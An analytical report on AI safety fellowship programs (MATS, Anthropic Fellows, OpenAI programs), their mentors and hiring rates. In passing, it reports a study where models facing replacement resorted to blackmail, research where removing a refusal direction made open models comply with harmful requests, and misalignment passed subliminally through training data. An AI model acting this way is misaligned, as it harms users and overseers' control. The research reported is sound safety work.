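Some people worry that safety training leads people into capabilities work at the labs. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 1.4% of respondents, or one person out of 72, had gone into such work. MATS attached an erratum to this figure, and other versions of the result give 3.7% and 4.1%. Neither is a possible share of 72 people, since two people would be 2.8% and three would be 4.2%, so they must come from a different number of responses or from a mistake. In a group this small, the percentages amount to about one person or about three.

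Non-response could matter more than the erratum, because alumni who had moved into capabilities work may have been reluctant to tell a safety program about it. If they were five times as common among non-respondents as among respondents, they would make up about 4% of all alumni. That is still low, but it is three times the reported figure, and nobody could have detected the difference from the survey alone.

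Kidd later estimated, in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs. He also said that very few worked at OpenAI in any role. Two percent of 446 would be about nine people. The estimate leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies and depends on how he classified jobs that improve both a model's behaviour and its usefulness as a product.

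The percentage is low partly because its denominator includes all the alumni at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Among alumni in either safety work at companies (22%) or capabilities work at frontier labs (2%), about one in 12 is in capabilities. The proportion at the labs must be higher, because some of the 22% work at start-ups. If half of them did, the proportion would be about one in six or seven.

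## Which mentors and labs took the most MATS fellows

No one appears to have published a full count of MATS fellows by mentor and lab. MATS lists its alumni's employers but not how many alumni work at each. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni but does not show which programs send the most people to which labs.

The available evidence, from mentors' posts and alumni profiles, is incomplete. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has the most documented former fellows at frontier labs, with seven as of summer 2025. Anthropic employs the most alumni whose names and mentors are public, but Google DeepMind may have hired more in total.

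### From mentor to employer

Lab researchers who mentor for MATS supervise fellows alongside their regular jobs. For winter 2024–25, MATS decided how many fellows each mentor would get based on its advisers' ratings and, for returning mentors, ratings from fellows and research managers as well. In winter 2023–24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants.

Nanda sees much of a fellow's work before the main program starts. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda (2025) planned to invite the 32 or so applicants who did best on his research test to a five-week online phase ending in a two-week project in pairs. About eight of them would continue to the 12-week program, where he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. With eight fellows in four pairs, the meetings take six hours a week, not counting the time he spends reading drafts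 and answering messages.

In a MATS survey of its winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. In return for their time, mentors get help with research and a chance to assess a possible colleague. Ryan Kidd has described MATS as a way for senior safety researchers to hire people they have watched work for up to 6.5 months, long enough to judge their values as well as their competence. That was roughly the length of the main program and extension at the time. A fellow who now does the 12-week program and the longest extension could work with the same mentor for almost 15 months, although mentors meet fellows less often during the extension.

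Many fellows have a paper by the end. Nanda reported that almost all his recent fellows had published one at a conference as joint first author. People at a lab who have never met a fellow can assess the research by reading the paper, and the mentor can tell them how much of it the fellow did.

If a mentor's team has a vacancy, the mentor may be able to hire the fellow directly. Otherwise, the mentor can recommend them to another team or employer. MATS noted, without giving numbers, that fewer mentors hired their fellows straight after the winter 2023–24 program than after the previous summer's. It suggested that this might be why funding became a bigger worry for fellows during the program.

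In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, fewer people said a mentor's reference had helped them (21) than mentioned better skills (32), a stronger CV (30) or professional connections (24). If all 123 respondents answered the question, about one in six credited a reference. The true share could be higher, because candidates don't always learn what a mentor told a hiring manager. But some of the 21 may have meant references for PhD places or grants. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations, so many fellows evidently left without all the help they wanted.

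Fellows can also get to know a lab through people other than their mentor. During the spring 2024 extension, MATS organised a visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows pitched their projects to safety researchers.

### An incomplete count by mentor

The table below combines Nanda's figures with the careers of alumni profiled on the MATS website. It is incomplete, so a mentor with no known placements may still have had many.

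| Mentor | Employer | MATS fellows | Where some of them went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | About 60, including about 50 alumni | Seven to interpretability research at frontier labs; two to lead teams at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | No published total; four profiled | Two to Anthropic; one each to Apollo Research and Timaeus |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | No published total; one profiled | Anthropic |
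| Sam Bowman | Anthropic | No published total; none profiled | Unknown |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI | No published total; none profiled | Unknown |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | No published total; one profiled | Redwood Research |

Nanda's total comes from *Neel Nanda*, MATS's description of his stream for winter 2027. His count of seven people at labs is about a year older, from when he had mentored 50 people, so 14% of them were at frontier labs. Eight of the 50 were probably still in the program. If none of those eight had a lab job yet, 17% of his former fellows were at labs. Nanda counted only people doing interpretability research, so including any who did other work at labs would raise both percentages.

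Arthur Conmy is the clearest example of a fellow whose mentor became his manager. He leads Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team and reports to Nanda. But Conmy had written several strong interpretability papers before Nanda supervised him, and he might have been a good candidate for the job without MATS. Joseph Bloom, now at the UK AI Security Institute, was also one of Nanda's fellows.

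Nanda has supervised more than 30 MATS papers. In one, his fellows found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests. Removing it took little compute and made openly available models comply. Another paper used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into simpler features, to study why models make things up. His fellows also wrote the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's better-known papers on the technique. Transcoders replace part of a model with an approximation that is easier to interpret. Nanda says the refusal paper inspired projects at several frontier labs, so a fellow can become known at labs other than the mentor's.

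Nanda leads partly because he has supervised so many people. In winter 2023–24 he had ten of the cohort's 63 fellows, while the average across all 23 mentors was fewer than three. A mentor with two fellows could see both hired by a lab and still have far fewer hires than Nanda.

The evidence on Hubinger's fellows comes from four profiles in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein work at Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems develop during training. MATS picked these profiles to attract applicants, so they don't show what share of Hubinger's fellows join Anthropic.

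Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, when he mentored Treutlein in summer 2022. They wrote a paper together on the risks of AI systems that make predictions. Hubinger was working at Anthropic by the time Treutlein joined. A count of hires by lab mentors would miss Treutlein if it used Hubinger's employer at the time of the program.

Dan Valentine, the only one of Perez's fellows profiled, now does safety research at Anthropic. In MATS's *Dan Valentine*, he thanks "Ethan", almost certainly Perez, for discussing the research at length and introducing him to people who became collaborators. He also says Ethan got the fellows access to more models and a lot of computing power. A mentor at a lab may be able to arrange this access more easily than one at a small nonprofit.

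MATS now lists Perez as a mentor in a group stream at Anthropic, where several researchers share the fellows, so future hires from the stream will be harder to credit to one person. They may also be hard to credit to one program. MATS describes a 2025 study of AI agents exploiting blockchain contracts as a joint project with the Anthropic Fellows Program, and both programs could count anyone Anthropic hired from that project.

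There is no comparable evidence of placements for Sam Bowman. MATS's mentor list for winter 2023–24 doesn't include him, and none of the alumni MATS profiles names him as their mentor.

Mentors outside the labs hire fellows too. Cody Rushing worked on AI control with Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research as an undergraduate and planned to continue after the program. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, said an earlier cohort led to the hiring of a researcher for her agenda. MATS lists Truthful AI, the nonprofit Owain Evans runs, among its alumni's employers, but doesn't say whether any of those alumni were Evans's own fellows.

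An outside mentor can also connect people to a lab. Evans was one of the mentors on a paper about subliminal learning that came out of Anthropic's own fellowship. In subliminal learning, one language model passes traits to another through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

These sources account for ten people at frontier labs: Nanda's seven, Panickssery, Treutlein and Valentine. Kidd's estimates of alumni working at companies suggest the full number is several times larger. Of the 13 alumni MATS profiles, three work at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Nanda didn't say how his seven were divided, so either Anthropic or Google DeepMind could be ahead. If four of the seven were at Google DeepMind and none at Anthropic, Google DeepMind would lead by four to three. OpenAI is probably well behind both, since Kidd said in late 2025 that very few alumni worked there.

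### Nina Panickssery

Panickssery's career is the best-documented example of a fellow joining her mentor's lab. Hubinger mentored her in MATS in summer 2023. According to MATS, the program led to her paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The paper, which Hubinger co-authored, won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. After MATS, Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist.

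The paper gives a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Panickssery and her co-authors used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the answer at the end. To study sycophancy, they could use a multiple-choice question in which the user states an opinion and only answer A agrees with it, then end one prompt with "A" and the other with "B".

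The researchers recorded one layer's activations at the answer letter, subtracted the activations for the non-sycophantic answer from those for the sycophantic one, and averaged the differences over many pairs:

Steering vector = average of (activations with sycophantic answer − activations with other answer)

Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to its subject. Averaging over many questions removes much of the remaining noise, such as the difference between the letters A and B, provided that the sycophantic answer isn't always the same letter. The resulting vector mostly represents sycophancy. While the model writes a reply, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the same layer:

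New activations = old activations + *c* × steering vector

A positive *c* makes the reply more sycophantic and a negative *c* makes it less so. If *c* is too far from zero, the text gets worse.

Changing a model's activations requires access to its internal workings, which companies don't usually give outsiders. But Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download, so Panickssery could do this research without access to Anthropic's models. Hubinger could still see how she worked on a problem that mattered to an alignment team.

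MATS doesn't say whether Hubinger recommended her, whether she joined his team, or when she moved to Anthropic. The award came about a year after her cohort, and Anthropic may have hired her by then.

Panickssery has since mentored MATS fellows herself. Hoogland became a mentor a year after starting as one of Hubinger's fellows in winter 2022–23. Former fellows who become mentors help choose and recommend later fellows, so a lab that hires a few people from an early cohort may gain several contacts with later ones.

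### Research topics and lab jobs

Fellows spend months on one kind of research, and many want to continue it in their next job. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 44% of the research was on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, areas where all three frontier labs had teams. Another 18% was on evaluations and demonstrations of what AI systems can do, 8% on agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act), and 3% on formal verification (using mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification).

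A fellow who wanted to continue in interpretability had few options outside the labs. Nanda recommended the teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and named Apollo Research and academic groups as the main alternatives. He thought that oversight research generally needed a lot of computing power and access to the most capable models. Fellows who worked on evaluations had better options outside the labs, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

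Before that cohort's career fair, MATS asked fellows which organisations they most wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Only 23 of the 63 fellows answered, and MATS apparently forgot to include Microsoft as an option. Fellows may also want to meet an employer without wanting to work there, and MATS didn't ask whether they would prefer to start an organisation. But the previous summer's fellows had given similar answers, so the low response rate probably doesn't explain the labs' popularity.

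It is hard to tell how much the research topics caused this preference. Some people probably chose interpretability because they already wanted to work at a lab with a good interpretability team. Kidd also saw a growing belief that the most useful alignment research would happen at the labs and at outside evaluators with special access to the labs' models. People who believed that would have reason to prefer a lab, whatever they had worked on at MATS.

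Many fellows whose topics suited the labs didn't have a mentor who worked at one. Kidd said that 27% of the fellows whom mentors rated at least six out of ten for their commitment to reducing AI risk had a lab mentor, compared with 63% of those with lower ratings. The higher-rated group made up 85% of the fellows, so about 32% of the cohort had a lab mentor:

(0.85 × 27%) + (0.15 × 63%) ≈ 32%

That is about 20 people, and Nanda's ten fellows would be half of them. But 61% of the cohort's research was on interpretability, oversight or control, so many fellows must have worked with a mentor at a university or nonprofit on research that interested the labs. These fellows could show their papers to a lab, but their mentors couldn't hire them there.

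A fellow's topic doesn't determine where they later work, even when their mentor works at a lab. Bloom worked on interpretability with Nanda, then used his expertise in the British government. While in Hubinger's stream, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and he now runs an organisation that studies this.

After winter 2023–24, MATS planned to reduce interpretability to 35% of its research for the next summer and increase oversight and control to 27%, which would have left their combined share almost unchanged at 62%. By Kidd's interview around the start of 2026, that share had fallen to 44%, and the share for evaluations had grown. More recent fellows may therefore go to a wider range of employers, although the labs also hire people to evaluate models. MATS would need to publish fellows' destinations by cohort and research topic for anyone to check this.

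## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic pays for the Anthropic Fellows Program, supplies most of its mentors, and decides afterwards whether to offer the fellows jobs. Since late 2025 it has published several hiring percentages, but they cover different groups of fellows, and some count job offers while others count people who joined Anthropic.

### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

Anthropic announced the program in December 2024. Over the previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which led to papers at leading conferences. The pilot formalized these collaborations by adding a stipend and open applications. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows, mainly mid-career technical professionals moving into safety research, for six months starting in March 2025. It wanted each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first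 author.

Anthropic may also use "fellow" for some of the earlier collaborators. It credits a fellow with a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and says the method became a key part of the protections on some of its more capable models. But its research blog lists what looks like the same method in November 2024, before the program was announced.

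In August 2025, Anthropic asked applicants for at least two months of full-time work and ideally six. By January 2026, it had set the length at four months and was recruiting for cohorts in May and July. Another cohort was due to begin in late September or October, and the next starts in January 2027. More than 200 people had taken part by early July 2026. Anthropic still gave that number in November, so the total is probably higher.

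The terms changed as the program grew:

| | Pilot, 2025 | Cohorts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Stipend for the whole program | about $55,000 | about $65,000 |
| Monthly research budget per fellow | about $10,000 | about $15,000 |
| Research budget for the whole program | about $60,000 | about $60,000 |

The pilot figures come from Anthropic's original announcement. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives the same stipend and computing budget for the later cohorts as Anthropic's postings. The weekly stipend rose by 83%, but the total stipend rose by only about 20% because the program is now two months shorter. A fellow's total research budget hasn't changed.

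The current stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year. MATS pays less but covers housing and meals. A mid-career engineer would usually find it easier to leave a job for Anthropic's program than for MATS.

### Getting in

Applicants submit a form and references, then go through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They must be fluent in Python. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and Anthropic says it cares much more about their ability to do research than about their credentials.

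According to cleverhack, a May 2026 guide put the program's acceptance rate at about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, which would mean at least 32 places. The estimate is second-hand, and it isn't clear which round it describes. MATS, by comparison, accepted 5.7% of its summer 2026 applicants.

Fellows must already have permission to work full-time in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and must stay in that country during the program. They can work remotely or in a shared workspace in Berkeley or London, where mentors visit them. Anthropic said in January 2026 that it couldn't sponsor visas for fellows, although it does sponsor them for many regular employees. MATS sponsors visas for fellows who need them. A researcher without a work permit could therefore do MATS and later get a visa through a job at Anthropic, but couldn't do Anthropic's fellowship.

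Fellows must be able to work in a country where Anthropic recruits, which probably makes them easier to hire. Some MATS fellows who wanted lab jobs had trouble with visas. Anthropic also looks for applicants interested in a full-time job there. Both criteria tend to raise the share of fellows who join Anthropic, even if the fellowship teaches people no more than MATS does.

A third-party partner formally employs the fellows. This could be Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace and manages the applications, but Anthropic's January 2026 posting describes Constellation only as its official recruiting partner.

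### Pitches and public tools

Anthropic's researchers pitch projects at the start of the fellowship. Fellows choose among them and work out the details with their mentor. The mentor has usually found a question that matters to Anthropic before the fellow arrives, so the fellow has more say over the experiments than over the general direction.

The possible mentors listed in January 2026 included Jan Leike, Sam Bowman, Ethan Perez and Nina Panickssery. Panickssery had joined Anthropic after MATS. Several of Anthropic's mentors also supervise fellows through MATS.

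Fellows work mainly with open models and models available through public APIs. This is probably because fellows are outsiders, and giving them access to unreleased models and internal code would create a security risk and make their work harder to publish. Using publicly available models also makes it easier for other researchers to repeat the experiments.

These tools limit what a mentor can learn about a possible employee. Anthropic describes its approach as "big science", with one team working on a few large research efforts. A fellow's project is much smaller and mostly happens outside Anthropic's systems. The mentor can see how well the fellow designs experiments and writes code, but learns less about how well they would work in a large shared codebase.

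### Subliminal learning

One of the program's best-known projects is the study of subliminal learning by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their co-authors. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans.

The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, although its training data contained no mention of them. The effect persisted even when the researchers rigorously filtered the data.

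The student picked up the teacher's preference for owls only when both models had started as copies of the same base model. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a coded message about owls, since a different model should have been able to learn that too.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numerical settings. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same settings, and the teacher gets its liking for owls from a small change *d* to them. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's output on some unrelated prompt responds to small changes in its settings. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step of size *s* changes the student's settings as follows:

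Student's change = *s* × *J*ᵀ*Jd*

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product with *d*:

*d* · (*s* × *J*ᵀ*Jd*) = *s* × |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. It moves at least partly towards it whenever the two outputs differ, even if the prompt only asks for numbers. This shows how imitating a model on one subject can affect behaviour on another, though the argument covers only a small step and doesn't guarantee that the student will like owls. It fails for a student with a different base model, because the same change in its settings would have a different effect.

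A liking for owls is harmless, but the same thing happened with misaligned behaviour. According to Anthropic's summary of one result, a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment even through written reasoning that looks aligned. AI companies often train new models on text from older ones, so they might pass on some of an older model's faults even after removing every harmful example from the text.

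The project gave mentors a good chance to judge how careful fellows were as researchers. A careless researcher could have stopped after finding the owl effect. To make the result convincing, the team had to check the numbers for leftover clues and test whether other base models behaved the same way. A mentor who watched this for months would know how a fellow reacts to a surprising result, which is hard to learn in an interview.

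### Open-source circuit tracing

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski's project tested their engineering skills more directly. They worked on open-source tools for tracing how a language model reaches an answer, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors.

The tools produce an attribution graph. Each point represents a feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity that often has a recognisable meaning. The links show how strongly one feature contributed to another, or to the next word the model wrote.

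If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and it answers "Austin", one possible graph would link a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and Texas to the answer. Another would link Dallas directly to Austin, suggesting that the model had memorised the association without working out the state.

The graph is a hypothesis about what happened, which a researcher can test by changing the value of a feature and seeing how the output changes. If the graph is right, turning down the Texas feature should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing it with a California feature might make the model answer "Sacramento". If neither change has much effect, the graph has missed something important. Anthropic says the graphs reveal only part of the model's steps.

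The public release lets other researchers make these graphs for supported models, annotate them, and run this kind of test. The fellows therefore had to write software that strangers could use, which is a higher standard than code for a single paper. Their mentors could judge both whether they understood the method and whether they could build something colleagues would use.

Another group of fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some resorted to blackmail or other harmful behaviour. Much of the work in such a study is designing a situation realistic enough for the result to matter.

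Anthropic's project lists include many fellows' names but not where they went afterwards. They don't show whether Cloud, Le, Hanna or Piotrowski joined the company, so readers can't compare the projects of fellows it hired with those of fellows it didn't.

### Offers and hires

The first published hiring figure was for the pilot cohort. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) reported on December 11, 2025, that, according to Anthropic, it had hired 40% of those fellows full-time. Anthropic also put the figure at over 40% in an early version of its program page. Later figures changed what they counted and whom they covered:

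| Date | Published figure | What it counts | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 40% | Joined Anthropic full-time | First cohort |
| January to March 2026 | Over 40% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| April to June 2026 | 25–50% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| July to November 2026 | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety | "Past cohorts" |

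The December figure probably covers very few people. If the pilot had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, "over 40%" would be about five to seven of them, and one more hire would raise the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The result is still impressive for a program whose fellows were mostly new to safety research.

The figure in the January posting was also over 40%, but it counted offers. Both figures could be accurate if nearly everyone who got an offer accepted it, or if many fellows from the first cohort had declined offers while later fellows had received fewer. Anthropic may also have reworded the December figure without noticing the difference.

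Anthropic was still using the January wording in late March but had replaced it with a range of 25–50% by April 11. The range most likely means that the rate was about 25% for the cohort with the fewest offers and about 50% for the cohort with the most. If so, the "over 40%" that applicants had read a few weeks earlier was too high for at least one cohort. The lower rate might have come from a recent cohort whose fellows were still interviewing.

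The latest figure, over 35%, is the most useful for judging the program as a route into safety work, because it counts people who took safety jobs. It also suggests that most fellows accept Anthropic's offers. If the overall offer rate was no higher than 50%, at least 70% of the fellows with offers must have accepted:

35% ÷ 50% = 70%

This assumes the offer and joining rates cover the same cohorts, which they may not. A fellow could also have reapplied and received an offer months after the program, too late to be counted in the April figure.

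The over-40% figure covers one small cohort, which had more time to find jobs, while the over-35% figure combines several cohorts. The change therefore doesn't show that later fellows did worse. To show whether the rate had changed, Anthropic would have to publish it for each cohort after the same length of time.

### Why 35% of 200 is not 70 hires

Anthropic reports that "more than 200 fellows" have participated since early 2025 and that "over 35% of fellows" from past cohorts were hired. These figures can't be multiplied to get about 70 hires, because the first counts all participants and the second covers only past cohorts.

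Anthropic's page already listed both numbers in early July 2026, when fellows who had started in May were about halfway through. If 40 of the 200 were still in the program, 35% of the remaining 160 would be 56 people. If 80 were still in it, the total would be 42. The total could be higher because both published numbers are given as "over" a figure, and more fellows may have joined since. The number of hires is probably in the dozens, but the published figures don't support a more precise estimate.

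Anthropic's figures for the share of fellows who published their work have also varied. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers. In the January posting, it applied the 80% to "previous cohorts", and by April it had narrowed this to "one of our earlier cohorts". It now says that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

The drop could come entirely from fellows who hadn't finished yet. Suppose that 40 of the 200 were in the middle of the program and had published nothing, while 130 of the other 160 had published something. The share would be 65% of all fellows, but 81% of those who had finished:

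130 ÷ 200 = 65%

130 ÷ 160 = 81%

Anthropic also changed its measure from "produced papers" to "published work." The first could include unreleased manuscripts, while the second would exclude them but could include software or blog posts. Anthropic's examples include Petri, a tool for testing how models behave. These numbers aren't good evidence that fellows became less productive as the program grew, though that may have happened.

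### Security, engineering and policy tracks

In January 2026, the program had a separate posting for security fellows. Anthropic said it was running the security fellowship in partnership with the safety program. It argued that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity and wanted researchers to help defenders use AI. Useful experience included finding software vulnerabilities or testing systems by attacking them with permission.

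One fellows' project shows how closely this work can overlap with safety. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, programs that control money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was evidence that AI systems could already profit from such attacks without human help. Someone who continued this research to measure or prevent misuse would be doing safety work in the sense used here, though someone hired to protect the company's ordinary software might not be.

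By May 2026, Anthropic (2026) was recruiting for five tracks:

- AI safety
- AI security
- Machine learning systems and performance
- Reinforcement learning
- Economics and societal impacts, later called the Anthropic Institute Fellows

Anthropic also changed its description of the program. In January, the purpose was to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In the May posting for economics and policy fellows, it was to "foster AI research and engineering talent", and the wording about applicants' motives was also broader. Anthropic said it was expanding the program to other teams because the safety fellowship had been successful.

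Performance engineers typically make models faster or cheaper to train and run, which helps with both safety experiments and building more powerful models. Reinforcement learning also has both uses, because developers can reward a model for following safety rules or for solving harder programming problems. A fellow's track therefore doesn't show whether they would join a safety team.

The economics and policy track is just as hard to classify. Its mentors include economists such as Peter McCrory and, for policy, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Some projects cover AI's effects on jobs. Others examine whether new models help cyber attackers more than defenders, or which measurements could give early warning that AI systems are speeding up their own development.

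One of the track's past projects was close to alignment research. Jifan Zhang and colleagues examined model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. They wrote more than 300,000 questions that forced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI to choose between conflicting values, and found thousands of contradictions and unclear passages in the specifications. If Anthropic hired a fellow to continue this research, that could reasonably count as a safety hire, even though the fellow came from the economics and policy track.

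The new tracks will also affect the joining rate. Suppose a cohort has 60 safety and security fellows and 40 in the other tracks, and Anthropic hires 40% of each group. If everyone hired works in the area of their track, Anthropic can report that 40% of fellows joined the company, or that 24% joined to work on safety. The second figure is lower only because the cohort includes people who never planned to work on safety. For a fair comparison with the pilot, Anthropic would need to report the safety track separately.

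The word "fellow" is also confusing because Anthropic runs other fellowships. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two that begin in January 2027 and mostly recruit experts with doctorates. These fellows will mainly do capabilities work, helping Claude reason better in fields such as biology, economics and law. An earlier group of more than 20 STEM fellows produced data that Anthropic now uses in training. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* also offers different terms from the Fellows Program, with $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and access to internal evaluation tools.

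Claude Corps participants are also called fellows, but they won't be training as AI researchers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), the program will place 1,000 early-career people with American nonprofits for a year to help those organizations use Claude. Anyone counting alumni by searching online profiles for "Anthropic Fellow" would have to separate all these groups.

### The Anthropic Residency

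Anthropic also wants people who have already led large technical projects in other fields. A new round of the Anthropic Residency is aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers. Residents don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic set a deadline of November 22, 2026, for this round, and Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) dates the British listing to October 28.

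Anthropic argues that, as models improve, AI research depends more on choosing a good research agenda and judging what is worth doing. Senior people from other fields may already be good at this and mainly need to learn about AI. The residency therefore includes time for private study, talks and regular meetings with a mentor. Possible mentors include Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Sara Price, who has a background in data science and now leads a team working on alignment training.

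Residents work on problems that suit their experience and that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. They can stay for six weeks, three months or six months, with access to frontier models and a computing budget. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks and $175,000 to $250,000 for six months. By comparison, a fellow earns about $65,000 in four months.

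Anthropic was already advertising a residency in 2024, for people with research or software experience who had studied deep learning, often on their own. The new round is for more senior people, and Anthropic says it adapts the model of the Fellows Program.

Residents won't necessarily all join safety teams, although Anthropic presents the residency as a route into making AI safe and beneficial. The British listing includes teams for machine learning systems and reinforcement learning as well as alignment and security. Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Most of its full-time research jobs require living in San Francisco, so a professor who could do a six-week residency remotely might still have to turn down a permanent job.

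## OpenAI's Scholars, Fellows, Residency and Safety Fellowship

OpenAI began training newcomers to AI in 2018, more than six years before Anthropic announced its fellowship. Most of OpenAI's programs have prepared people for technical jobs anywhere in the company, so the programs' hiring figures cover much more than safety teams. The first cohort of the Safety Fellowship, OpenAI's one mentored program for safety research, doesn't finish until February 2027.

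| | Scholars | Fellows | Residency | Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 2018 | 2018 | April 2022 | September 2026 |
| Length | 3 to 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Almost 5 months |
| Status | Outsider with a stipend | Paid apprentice | Employee | Outsider with a stipend |
| Pay | $10,000 a month in 2020–21 | Similar to a software internship | $18,300 a month in 2026 | $3,850 a week |
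| Subject | Deep learning | AI research | AI research, and at first software engineering | Safety and alignment |
| Published hiring result | Some joined OpenAI | All six in the second class | "Really high", with no number | None yet |

### Scholars and Fellows

In March 2018, OpenAI launched its Scholars program, which offered 6 to 10 stipends to people from underrepresented groups (OpenAI, 2018). Scholars spent three months studying deep learning and released an open-source project. According to OpenAI, the first class included software engineers who had worked at Google and Microsoft, so some scholars were experienced programmers who were new to deep learning.

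OpenAI (2019) hoped that some scholars would join the company, but mainly wanted to improve diversity in the field. A placement rate that counted only jobs at OpenAI would therefore understate the program's success, because it would exclude, for example, a scholar who took a machine learning job at a hospital.

The program later became longer and better funded. For the class that started in October 2020, OpenAI (2020) offered $10,000 a month for six months, computing power and a weekly video call with a mentor. OpenAI (2021) listed AI safety among that class's research topics, alongside subjects such as generative modeling, so scholars could work on safety but didn't have to.

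The Fellows program was closer to a hiring scheme. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) describes it as a paid apprenticeship for people who wanted to become AI researchers but had no formal background in the field. Fellows spent two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the proposed project. OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could join full-time afterwards. The suggested topics included robotics, generative models and training several AI systems that interact, none of which is mainly about safety.

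OpenAI hired "a number of" the six fellows in the first class. One of the six, Sam McCandlish, later co-founded Anthropic, so a count of alumni now at OpenAI would miss him. OpenAI hired all six fellows in the second class (OpenAI, 2019). In a group this small, that would happen about a quarter of the time even if each fellow had only an 80% chance of being hired. OpenAI didn't say which teams they joined.

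### One in six of the technical staff

When OpenAI announced the Residency, it said its mentorship programs had led to more than 20 full-time hires over three years, "representing one in six members of our technical staff". That staff included software engineers as well as researchers, and would have numbered about 126 to 150 if the programs had produced 21 to 25 hires.

OpenAI didn't say how many people had taken part, but its announcements allow a rough guess. There were four Scholars classes, and OpenAI planned 6 to 10 places in the first and eight in the third. The first two Fellows classes had six people each, and OpenAI was recruiting for a third in 2019. If the other classes were about the same size, the programs had about 50 places:

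(4 × 8) + (3 × 6) = 50

More than 20 hires from 50 places would be a joining rate of over 40%, close to the rates Anthropic has reported for its fellowship. This estimate could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, because some people were both Scholars and Fellows, and OpenAI may have hired some of the earliest participants before the three-year period began. The estimate also counts hires into every kind of technical job.

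OpenAI named three former participants in the announcement. Christine McLeavey managed its Multimodal team, and Christina Kim was a software engineer on its Applied AI team. Jonathan Ward, who had been both a Scholar and a Fellow, was about to return as a full-time researcher on the Alignment team. His case shows that the early programs could lead to a safety team. But OpenAI chose these examples to promote the Residency, so they don't show what share of its hires went into safety.

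### Inside a research team

OpenAI dropped most of the coursework when it replaced the Scholars and Fellows programs with the Residency. The first round had one track for software engineers and another for researchers from sciences outside machine learning.

The fullest account of how the Residency works comes from an August 2024 information session, which OpenAI (2025) posted online. Jackie Hehir, who ran the program, wanted people with research ability who hadn't specialized in AI. Applicants didn't need a degree, and OpenAI had hired professional poker players because they were good at statistics. But applicants had to be very good programmers and comfortable with linear algebra, statistics and probability. Hehir said the technical standard was as high as for permanent staff, though the interviews didn't require advanced knowledge of machine learning.

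Each resident joins one team and has a mentor there, with whom they work closely for the first 60 to 90 days, starting with an initial project. The resident then takes on a larger one and presents the results halfway through the program and at the end. Hehir described these projects as important to the company and said that mentors don't hand out daily tasks.

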